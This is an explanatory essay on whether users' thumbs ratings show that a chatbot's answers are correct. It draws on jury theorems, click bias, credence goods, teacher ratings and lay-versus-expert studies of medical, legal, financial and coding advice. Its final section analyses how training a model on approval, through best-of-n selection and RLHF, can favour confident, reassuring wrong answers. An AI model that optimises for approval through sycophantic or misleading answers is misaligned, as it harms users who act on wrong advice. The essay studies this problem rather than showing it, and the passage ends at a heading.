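One person's judgement may be unreliable, but perhaps the mistakes of a company's millions of users average out. The mathematical case for this idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied majority votes between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half. The votes must also be independent, so that learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1.

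If voters make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The lay raters in the worked case are more accurate than that individually. They approve 720 correct answers and reject 40 wrong ones, so 76% of their verdicts are right. If their errors were also independent, a majority of 101 would almost never be wrong.

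Users' errors are not independent, though, even if they all click in private and have never met. According to the encyclopedia, anything that influences several voters at once will usually make them right together or wrong together. Many patients know ibuprofen as an ordinary over-the-counter painkiller, and many of them will conclude that it is safe to take with other medicines. Raters who judge the same answer also read the same confident wording, which may sway them in the same direction.

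Looking at one answer at a time can restore independence. Given what people commonly believe about ibuprofen, one patient's mistake may no longer help to predict another's. But Condorcet's other condition, that each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, must then hold for each answer separately, and it fails for the wrong answers. Lay raters approve each correct answer with probability 0.90 but reject each wrong answer with probability only 0.20. A large majority would therefore approve each of the 1,000 answers, whether right or wrong. Of the approved answers, 80% would be correct, which is the same share as with no raters and slightly below the 81.8% from a single lay rater.

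Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved that larger groups of voters can do better than smaller ones even if voters are more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. Their theorem requires such questions to be balanced by easier ones. For example, if voters are right 20% of the time on some questions, they must be right 80% of the time on at least as many others. As the group grows, its reliability levels off below 1. It approaches the probability that voters are more likely to be right than wrong on a question, plus half the probability that they are equally likely to be either.

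The lay raters don't meet even this weaker condition, because they judge the wrong answers correctly 20% of the time and there are no answers they judge correctly 80% of the time. A larger group can be less accurate here because the extra patients have the same misconception. A majority vote of 5 is right about 80.5% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only 80%.

Instead of taking a majority vote, a company could reject answers whose approval falls below a higher cut-off, but this relies on all wrong answers being about equally convincing. If every correct answer got 90% approval and every wrong one 80%, a cut-off of 85% would separate them almost perfectly, given a few thousand clicks on each. But if some wrong answers get 95% and some correct but unwelcome ones get 70%, the same cut-off keeps the wrong answers and rejects the correct ones. In ordinary use, there is also rarely more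 than one person to judge an answer, because the chatbot writes each one for a single user. A reward model therefore has to pool clicks on similar answers, and pooling will not remove a misconception that runs through all of them.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that errors cluster by question. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) had people look up information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When its first answer was wrong, participants' chances of reaching the right one varied more between questions than between people (standard deviations of 1.86 and 1.02 on the log-odds scale). The researchers attribute this to one question that participants did especially badly on, so the pattern may not be general. Trust in the chatbot, another influence that many users share, helped participants when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

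Patients and pharmacists also differ in competence, whereas Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent. Adding less competent voters can make a majority less reliable, and thousands of patients would outvote a few pharmacists unless the company gave the pharmacists' ratings more weight.

### Who clicks and who doesn't

So far we have assumed that every rater judges every answer, but real users choose whether to click. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and 90% are satisfied. Of the satisfied users, 0.5% click thumbs-up, while 3% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, perhaps because annoyance is a stronger motive. The company receives 450 thumbs-ups and 300 thumbs-downs, so it measures an approval rate of 60% when the real one is 90%. With ten times as many users, it would receive 4,500 and 3,000, and the measured rate would still be 60%.

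These click rates are invented, but the total of 750 clicks from 100,000 people is in line with the low rates that companies have published. The company could correct for the two rates if they were known and stable, but they probably aren't stable. A friendlier farewell, for example, might double the rate at which satisfied users click. That would bring 900 thumbs-ups and raise measured approval to 75%, so the farewell would look like a success in an A/B test even though no more users were satisfied.

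The same imbalance makes users look better at catching errors than they are. Suppose a million answers get the lay raters' approval rates, and 0.5% of approvals and 3% of disapprovals again lead to a click. Users like 160,000 of the 200,000 wrong answers and click thumbs-up on 800 of them. They dislike the other 40,000 and click thumbs-down on 1,200. An expert reviewing the rated answers would find 2,000 wrong ones, 60% of them with a thumbs-down, even though users disliked only 20% of all the wrong answers. Most of the plausible errors are missing from the data because people who are content with an answer seldom click.

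To estimate fairly how often the chatbot is correct, the company would have to draw answers at random from all its conversations, including answers nobody rated, and have someone qualified check them.

### What the asker can check

The size of *b* depends largely on what the user can find out before clicking. Economists classify goods in a way that fits this problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that Phillip Nelson separated search goods from experience goods in 1970. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they buy. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. A car repair is a typical example, because the car may run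 well whether or not it needed the new part.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey of research on credence goods, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), points out that customers still worry about being cheated after they have paid the bill. Much of this research is about sellers who exploit customers' inability to judge what they bought. A chatbot can give bad advice without anyone cheating, but the customer has the same difficulty judging it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studies AI advice in medicine, law and finance as part of the market for credence goods.

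A chatbot's answers fall into all three groups. A request for a rhyming birthday poem produces a search good, since the user can see at once whether it rhymes. Harder requests differ in whether there is a visible outcome, meaning a result that the user can check before giving a verdict:

| Answer | What the asker can check before clicking | What could reveal an error later |
|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes | The crash, as soon as they run it | Nothing more is needed |
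| Code with a hidden security flaw | That it runs and produces the expected output | A security review or an attack |
| A dosage | Whether it matches the packet, if they look | A pharmacist, side effects or a treatment that fails |
| A tax position | Whether the calculation adds up and the bill is lower | An accountant, or an audit years afterwards |
| A translation into a language they can't read | Names, numbers and length | Anyone who reads the language |

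Code that crashes is an experience good, and users who run it will rarely approve it, so *b* should be close to zero. Code with a hidden security flaw is a credence good for most people who ask for code. It passes every test they can run, so they are about as likely to approve it as secure code, and *b* is close to *a*. Reliable thumbs data about crashes therefore doesn't show that thumbs data is reliable for programming in general, even when it comes from the same user.

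Users can misjudge a chatbot's dosage advice even after seeing the outcome. Many minor illnesses clear up on their own, so a patient who takes too little may recover and credit the chatbot. A patient harmed by the dose may blame the illness, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating. The problem is worse with tax advice, because users are happier with a wrong position that saves them money than a correct one that doesn't, and they may never learn of the error unless the tax authority examines the return.

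The translation is different because a bilingual friend could spot a serious mistake in a minute. Whether an answer is a credence good therefore depends on who is asking, since a security engineer would find some flaws that a beginner would miss. It also depends on when users rate the answer. If they do so within minutes, an answer whose result arrives next month is in practice a credence good too.

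### Student ratings of teachers

Universities have relied on lay ratings of an expert service for decades. Most colleges in North America ask students to rate their teachers near the end of a course, and many use the results in decisions about pay and promotion. Students can judge how clear and friendly a teacher was more easily than how much they learned. Their ratings can be compared with exam results, a check that most chatbot conversations lack.

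The best comparisons use courses taught in many parallel sections, each with its own teacher but with the same outline and exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, the sections with the best ratings should have the best exam results. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results. Universities cited this finding for decades as proof that the ratings work.

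Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, re-examined the underlying studies. Cohen had given some studies with only five sections the same weight as much larger ones. Small studies produce extreme correlations by chance, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones. Across 97 studies, Uttl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 when they weighted each study by its size, and 0.12 after they also corrected for this small-study bias. At 0.12, ratings account for little more than 1% of the variation in exam results. In the 34 studies that allowed for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

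Even these studies leave open whether an end-of-course exam measures lasting knowledge. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) tested this using the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random and makes them take later courses that build on the first, even if they did badly in the first. Introductory calculus professors also divided up the marking by question, so a lenient professor couldn't raise the grades of only their own class. Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor had added to students' results in calculus and in the later courses.

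In Carrell and West's study, professors with better student ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but worse in later courses, with a correlation of −0.31. The professor who ranked last on later results was sixth in the student ratings. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught closely to the exam while others gave a deeper understanding, though they can't confirm this. The differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better changed a student's results by about 5% of a standard deviation.

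The calculus result was the more visible outcome, and the later courses were the less visible one. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* reports a randomised experiment with a similar finding. Physics students learned more in classes where they worked actively on problems than in lectures by highly rated instructors, but felt that they had learned less. They may have taken the effort as a sign of poor teaching, much as a patient may find a cautious answer unhelpful.

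Benton and Li (2019), who defend student ratings, complain in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* that Carrell and West asserted without evidence that professors can win better ratings by inflating grades or cutting content. That is a fair criticism of Carrell and West's introduction, but it doesn't affect the random assignment or the correlations. Benton and Li also cite a study of a rating product from their employer, the IDEA Center. Students' reports of progress on the goals relevant to a course correlated with their results on four of its five exams, while their reports on irrelevant goals did not.

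Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2011) combined nine earlier meta-analyses, covering 193 studies, and found a small-to-medium overall effect. Any small-study bias in those meta-analyses would also affect this estimate, so Uttl and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide to how much students learn.

A stronger defence is that students are good witnesses to some things. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, stress that students observe the classroom first-hand over many sessions. *Capturing the subject-specific quality of mathematics instruction* found that students' ratings of their own understanding agreed with expert observers' judgements of the teaching. These ratings also predicted how much the students learned, after allowing for their interest, ability and prior knowledge. So the wording of the question matters, and "did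 you understand this?" may get a more useful answer than "was this teacher good?", whereas a thumbs button comes with no specific question.

Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed recent studies and found the same split between end-of-course tests and later courses. They recommend keeping student ratings but not judging teachers on them alone.

The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Teachers of the same course may differ only slightly in how much their students learn, which makes it hard for any rating to rank them. The difference between a safe answer about warfarin and ibuprofen and a dangerously wrong one is larger, and could be easier to notice. But the students had spent months with their teachers, while a chatbot user may have read a single answer.

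## What laypeople approve in medicine, law, finance and software

The earlier worked case used invented numbers, with lay raters approving 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. Estimates of the true approval rate (*a*) and the false approval rate (*b*) from an experiment on medical advice are even closer together.

### Medical answers from an early model

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer health questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. On the physicians' combined scores, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy, according to the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

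Next, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with one answer to each, without knowing who had written it. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Participants said whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales.

| | Low-accuracy AI | High-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 87% | 95% | 81% |
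| Trustworthy | 4.06 | 4.26 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.77 | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' answers on every measure. If "valid" counts as a thumbs-up, the first row gives *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.87. If a company kept only those of the 150 AI answers that such raters approved, the accurate share would rise from 56% to 58%. Rejections would be more informative, since about two-thirds of the rejected answers would be low-accuracy, but the raters would reject only one answer in twelve.

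One of the published examples shows why the errors were hard to see. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who has heard of emphysema as a lung disease has no reason to object to that answer, and the caution makes it sound responsible.

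Participants also tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly what chance would predict, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Asking users how sure they are might therefore not help a company identify unreliable judgements.

These estimates of *a* and *b* are rough, since they rest on 30 answers of each kind. "Low accuracy" was also a broad category that included answers to which one physician said yes and the other three said maybe, so some were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who didn't know found no significant difference. If some of the low-accuracy answers were acceptable, laypeople were right to approve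 them, and the true *b* could be lower than 0.87.

The doctors' answers were also not hard to match. They were brief replies on a public website, and some contain typing errors or pasted fragments of the question. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand. The result shows that laypeople liked fluent AI answers at least as much as hurried human ones, but not that they can't tell good medical advice from bad. The participants also only imagined being the patient, so they lacked a patient's worry and knowledge of the case.

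### Newer medical chatbots

GPT-3 is several generations old, but Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a smaller comparison using the newer models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

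| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

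The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople trusted all three about equally. The other two lay scales did separate the models, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay ratings barely did so. Lay ratings of actionability, meaning whether the advice gives clear steps to take, ranked the models in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings, with an even wider gap between first and last. Lay ratings of ease of understanding ranked them in the opposite order, so a company that chose the model laypeople found easiest to understand would have chosen the one physicians found least accurate. A thumbs-up probably combines all three lay judgements in unknown proportions.

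The team also checked whether laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians found more accurate. They did for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47), but the correlations for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03) were not distinguishable from zero. Laypeople did put more trust in the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more logically consistent (0.50). This makes sense, because a layperson can often tell whether an argument is consistent without knowing whether its premises are true. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand (−0.37).

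Eight of the 45 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Raters within each group agreed only moderately (about 0.5 in both groups), so even a perfect underlying match between lay trust and medical accuracy would produce a correlation of only about 0.5. The Gemini result is therefore about as strong as it could have been, and the ChatGPT and Claude results are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they look. The ten laypeople had an average age of 25, and half were studying for a first degree.

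### Legal advice

The best-known experiments on legal advice measured preference rather than correctness. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Three specialist lawyers answered them, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 100 laypeople read nine answers from each source, one at a time, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

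Participants who didn't know the source gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' 6.74. This small preference replicated in a second experiment with 78 new participants, where the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. With averages this high, most of the advice would probably have got a thumbs-up whoever wrote it.

When participants in the first experiment knew the source, the difference shrank to 7.42 against 7.30 and was not significant. Chatbot users always know the source, so the blind result may overstate how much they would favour a chatbot over a lawyer. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart. They ranked a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than one of the model's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

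Schneiders and colleagues state that they didn't evaluate the accuracy of the advice, so neither *a* nor *b* can be estimated. In one published example, the lawyer and the model gave conflicting advice to a homeowner whose council had rejected the colour and material of a fence. The lawyer replied that a fence within the legal height limits needs no planning permission, and that rules on colour or material apply only in special cases such as conservation areas and listed buildings. The model cited several sections of planning law and advised complying with the council. If the lawyer is right, the model's answer could lead the homeowner to give up a legal right without knowing it.

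Some evaluations of legal chatbots treat lay approval as a measure of accuracy. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025), for example, describes a system that asks users clarifying questions. The paper reports that 100 users scored four systems from 1 to 5 on accuracy and satisfaction and chose the one they would prefer to use, and that the new system came first on all three measures. The accuracy scores show how accurate the answers seemed to users, but the answers would have to be compared with the law to determine whether they were correct.

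Researchers at the Open University put family, employment, housing and consumer questions to several chatbots and found that most gave incorrect or misleading advice on family and employment. Some answers relied on outdated law. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a reader still can't tell from a well-written paragraph whether the law it describes is in force.

People could make up for this by checking the advice before they act on it. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal problems, most often to draft documents (77% of posts). About 17% of the posts mentioned checking the advice with another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In about 20%, the poster asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while there was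 still time to change course.

Owens and colleagues argue that people act on the advice because it looks like a lawyer's work and reassures them. That goes further than their evidence, since someone who checked with a solicitor may not have said so on Reddit. They also recorded what users said had happened, not whether the advice was sound. In one case, a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter written with AI. The tenant had good reason to click thumbs-up, but the landlord may have given in because the letter looked formal, in which case its legal argument was never tested.

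Some of the checks were also weak. Fifteen posters compared answers from several models, which may share the same mistakes. Others turned to Reddit, where the response depended on the forum. In the legal forums, 4 comments were mainly supportive and 26 mainly sceptical, while in the forums about AI tools 579 were supportive and 399 sceptical. The posts differed, so this isn't a clean test, but we would expect such a gap if people who know more law are harder to impress. Posts in the AI forums also drew about 15 times as many reactions each, so most of the feedback came from the more supportive forums.

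*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court may base a question on a mistaken idea of the law, which makes a wrong answer more likely. They are also the least able to spot the mistake, especially if the answer agrees with what they already believed. The paper does not measure this, but its argument matters for any estimate of *b*. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are lawyers, who get wrong answers 5% of the time and approve 20% of them. The other half are laypeople, who get wrong answers 20% of the time and approve 85% of them. The average of the two approval rates is about 53%, but users would approve 72% of all wrong answers, because most of them go to laypeople, who are more likely to approve them.

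### Financial advice

In finance, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared how satisfied people were with advice and how good the advice was in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They had 64 people discuss investments with advisers built on language models. The advisers were often as good as human ones at finding out what an investor wanted, but they struggled when the investor's needs conflicted. When an adviser misjudged those needs, its advice had little effect or steered the person towards unsuitable investments.

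Participants seemed not to notice how good the advice was. They trusted an adviser with an extroverted personality more and were more satisfied with it, although it gave worse advice. The study doesn't yield values for *a* and *b*, because people rated the advisers on scales and the advice was better or worse rather than right or wrong. But if a company had A/B tested these advisers on thumbs-ups, the extroverted one would probably have won.

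Users' ratings of financial advice would not necessarily be more accurate if they waited to see their returns. A retired person who puts all their savings into one company's shares has taken a bad risk even if the price doubles, and a sensible mix of funds can lose money in its first year. Users who had seen their returns would be partly rating the market, and it takes many investors or many years to separate its effect from the quality of the advice. An expert can judge whether an investment suits someone's age, income and plans on the day the chatbot recommends it.

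### Software

Programmers usually know something about software and can often run an answer to see if it works, but they still miss errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% wordy.

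They then showed pairs of answers to 12 programmers, who preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time. If the programmers would have approved the wrong answers whose errors they missed and no others, *b* would be about 0.4, less than half the figure for the medical answers. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 people and because someone may approve an answer despite noticing a small mistake. The programmers usually caught obvious errors but tended to miss those they could find only by running the code or reading the documentation. The answers' thorough, polite style also helped persuade them.

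ChatGPT now makes far fewer basic programming errors, so the 52% figure is out of date. Security flaws are a more lasting problem because insecure code can still run well. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer flaws.

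Another experiment found less harm. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, some with an AI assistant. The assisted students introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others'. The two studies used different tasks and early assistants, so neither gives a reliable rate for today's tools. The finding that people with an assistant overrated their code is more relevant to thumbs data, since a user who believes the code is secure will approve it.

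Experienced programmers can also be wrong about whether a tool has helped them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools are much stronger now, and the slowdown may well have disappeared. The developers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because they were experts and time is easy to measure.

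The same developers were strict about the code and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. People who can read code and have to maintain it are not easily satisfied by an answer that merely looks right, but a beginner who asks a chatbot for a whole app may never open the files.

### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

Length is the cue with the most direct experimental evidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did.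 When the researchers reworded the explanations to match that internal confidence, people's judgements improved.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies of doctors and patients, found that AI answers tend to be longer than doctors' and that patients often liked the extra detail. Sometimes the detail is useful, such as a sentence about bleeding for a patient on warfarin. But patients might equally approve of three extra sentences about stretching and heat packs.

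Length can't explain everything, though. The doctors' and GPT-3's answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment did not differ significantly in word count, and laypeople still rated the AI answers highly. In the legal experiments the model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170. They were also harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on Lix, a measure based on long words and long sentences. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

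Laypeople preferred medical answers that they found easier to understand, but legal answers that were harder to read. Perhaps readers in both cases were looking for signs that a competent professional had taken care. In a medical forum, those signs would be complete sentences without typing errors, and in a legal letter, formal language and section numbers. A language model can produce either style whether or not the content is correct.

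Laypeople's trust in an answer can also depend on who they think wrote it. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when they were labelled as a doctor's. The label made no significant difference for low-accuracy answers, so participants may have sensed that something was wrong with some of them, even if they could not say what.

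Citations ought to be a better cue than style, because a reader can look them up. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each one, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The system raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones.

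The harm occurred mostly when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians who had been right at first kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no citation supporting the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. But if citations can mislead experts in their own specialty, patients are unlikely to be safer.

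The citations also helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians judged the sources for each of 192 questions, and the published percentages imply that the system answered 168 correctly and 24 incorrectly. By majority vote, the physicians found at least one supporting source for 143 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones. If a supporting citation counts as approval, *a* is 0.85 and *b* is 0.46. This signal is much more useful than lay approval of the GPT-3 answers, but it required experts to read the sources.

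Most readers probably notice only that an answer has sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, on medical questions against criteria that physicians had written. The 320 summaries without sources scored about as well as the 3,140 with them, and summaries whose sources supported the text better did not score higher. This seems to contradict the dermatology result, but the tasks were different. A multiple-choice question has one best answer, and a source can show that the system picked the wrong one. A summary can also lose points by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it has a good source.

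### Errors that laypeople catch

Laypeople sometimes recognise the better answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% of the physicians', while the expert found them in 56% and 17%.

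The beginner noticed nearly as many errors in ChatGPT's answers as the expert did, and correctly identified the worse source. However, their agreement on which answers contained errors was poor. Even a beginner who evaluates drug advice for a study has been asked to look for mistakes and probably knows more than most patients. Seeing two answers to the same question also helps, because if they conflict on whether two drugs are safe together, the reader knows that one is wrong. The warfarin user saw only one answer and couldn't make that comparison.

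Lay and expert ratings can also agree about which chatbot is best. In *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, patients and specialists in China both rated the same one of three sets of chatbot answers as the most accurate. The patients' ratings were close together, with a median of 5 for all three sets, while the specialists gave that set a median of 5 and the other two a 4. With enough patients, even a slight preference can identify the better system. That helps in choosing between models, but it wouldn't help find individual wrong answers.

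Patients don't simply assume that a clear answer is correct. Those surveyed for *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* rated the medical accuracy of chatbots' answers lower than their comprehensibility, with medians of 4 and 5 respectively. However, they were describing chatbots in general, and a person who doubts chatbots in general can still be satisfied with a particular answer.

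### What stronger models leave behind

As models improve, the errors that remain may be harder for a layperson to see. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings for each of the three newer models, but gave two of those models middling marks for completeness. The pattern is clearer in AI Overviews. By one general check, 93% of them contained no incorrect information, although this check misses some errors, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* Yet the Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness, and 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content.

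Errors of omission are especially hard for laypeople to notice. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about back pain with the correct dose of ibuprofen, its common side effects and the advice to take it with food, but doesn't mention the interaction with blood thinners. Every sentence in the answer is true, but a pharmacist would immediately notice the missing warning. A patient would notice only if they already knew about the interaction.

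Patients can also miss the warning when an answer includes it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested how models respond to health questions that rest on a false assumption. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected the assumption, and in three the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, a model asked how to measure the success of a dangerous diet may advise against the diet and then explain what to monitor. The patient may well approve of the answer because it gives the information they wanted, without heeding the warning. The physicians also found that models tended to accept a user's assumed diagnosis, such as lymphoma, without first asking about other symptoms.

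No study has tested the same laypeople on old and new models' mistakes, so this evidence doesn't show that errors have become less visible over time. But thumbs-downs become a worse guide to errors as errors get rarer, even if people remain just as good at spotting them. If the rates from the GPT-3 experiment (*a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.87) held for a model that is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, laypeople would reject 6 or 7 of the 50 wrong ones and about 48 of the 950 correct ones. Only 12% of the rejected answers would be wrong, compared with 67% when the model was right 56% of the time. An expert who reviewed only the thumbs-downs would mostly read correct answers and would miss more than 40 wrong ones that users had liked.

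## How training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing

The experiments so far tested people's verdicts on answers from a fixed model. When a company trains on those verdicts, the answers change too, and the false approval rate *b* can rise as a result. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Raters approve some wrong answers.
2. Some features of an answer, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic, raise approval without making the answer more likely to be correct.
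3. The model can write answers with those features.
4. Training makes whatever raises approval more common.

If all four are true, training will spread those features, including to some wrong answers, which will then be harder to recognise. Wrong answers won't necessarily become more common. If being right is the surest way to win approval, the same training will make the chatbot more accurate.

### Picking the most approved answer

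The simplest way to optimise for approval is best-of-*n* selection. The chatbot writes *n* answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose a chatbot's answers to a question about two drugs are of three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and cautious | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong, with an obvious mistake | 20% | 40% |
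| Wrong, but confident and reassuring | 10% | 90% |

Suppose also that the reward model predicts these approval rates perfectly. The user then gets a reassuring wrong answer if the chatbot writes at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.9^*n*. They get an obvious mistake only if all *n* answers contain one, which has probability 0.2^*n*. Otherwise, they get a correct answer.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Accuracy | Approval | Wrong answers approved (*b*) |
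|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 77% | 80% | 81% |
| 4 | 65% | 83% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 86% | 90% |
| 16 | 19% | 88% | 90% |

Choosing between two answers improves accuracy because it removes many obvious mistakes. With 16 to choose from, a reassuring wrong answer nearly always appears and gets chosen, so approval reaches 88% while accuracy falls to 19%. Raters approved 80% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, so each click carried some information about correctness, but accuracy still fell because the answers with the highest approval were wrong.

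Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a chatbot against a reward model.) For any trait that an answer may have,

change in how often the trait appears = *n* × Cov(trait, *U*^(*n* − 1))

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together, and *U* is the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than this one. With *n* = 16, selection makes an answer at the 99th percentile nearly 14 times as likely to reach the user and an answer at the median about 2,000 times less likely. How often users see the trait therefore depends mainly on how common it is among the very highest-scoring answers.

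Shapira and colleagues find much the same for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Under light optimisation, a trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. A few answers with extreme scores can reverse this effect when optimisation is heavy, which is why accuracy in the table first rises and then falls.

It takes much less for the remaining wrong answers to become more convincing. On any one question, selection favours the wrong answers that people like over those they don't, so *b* can't fall as long as the scores match real approval. In the table, *b* rises from 57% to 81% at *n* = 2, even though accuracy improves. A rise in *b* alone is therefore weak evidence that training did harm, because training may only have removed the obvious mistakes. The number of wrong answers that users accept is a better measure, and it rises from 17 per 100 questions to 19 at *n*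 = 2 and 73 at *n* = 16.

### Whether the premises hold

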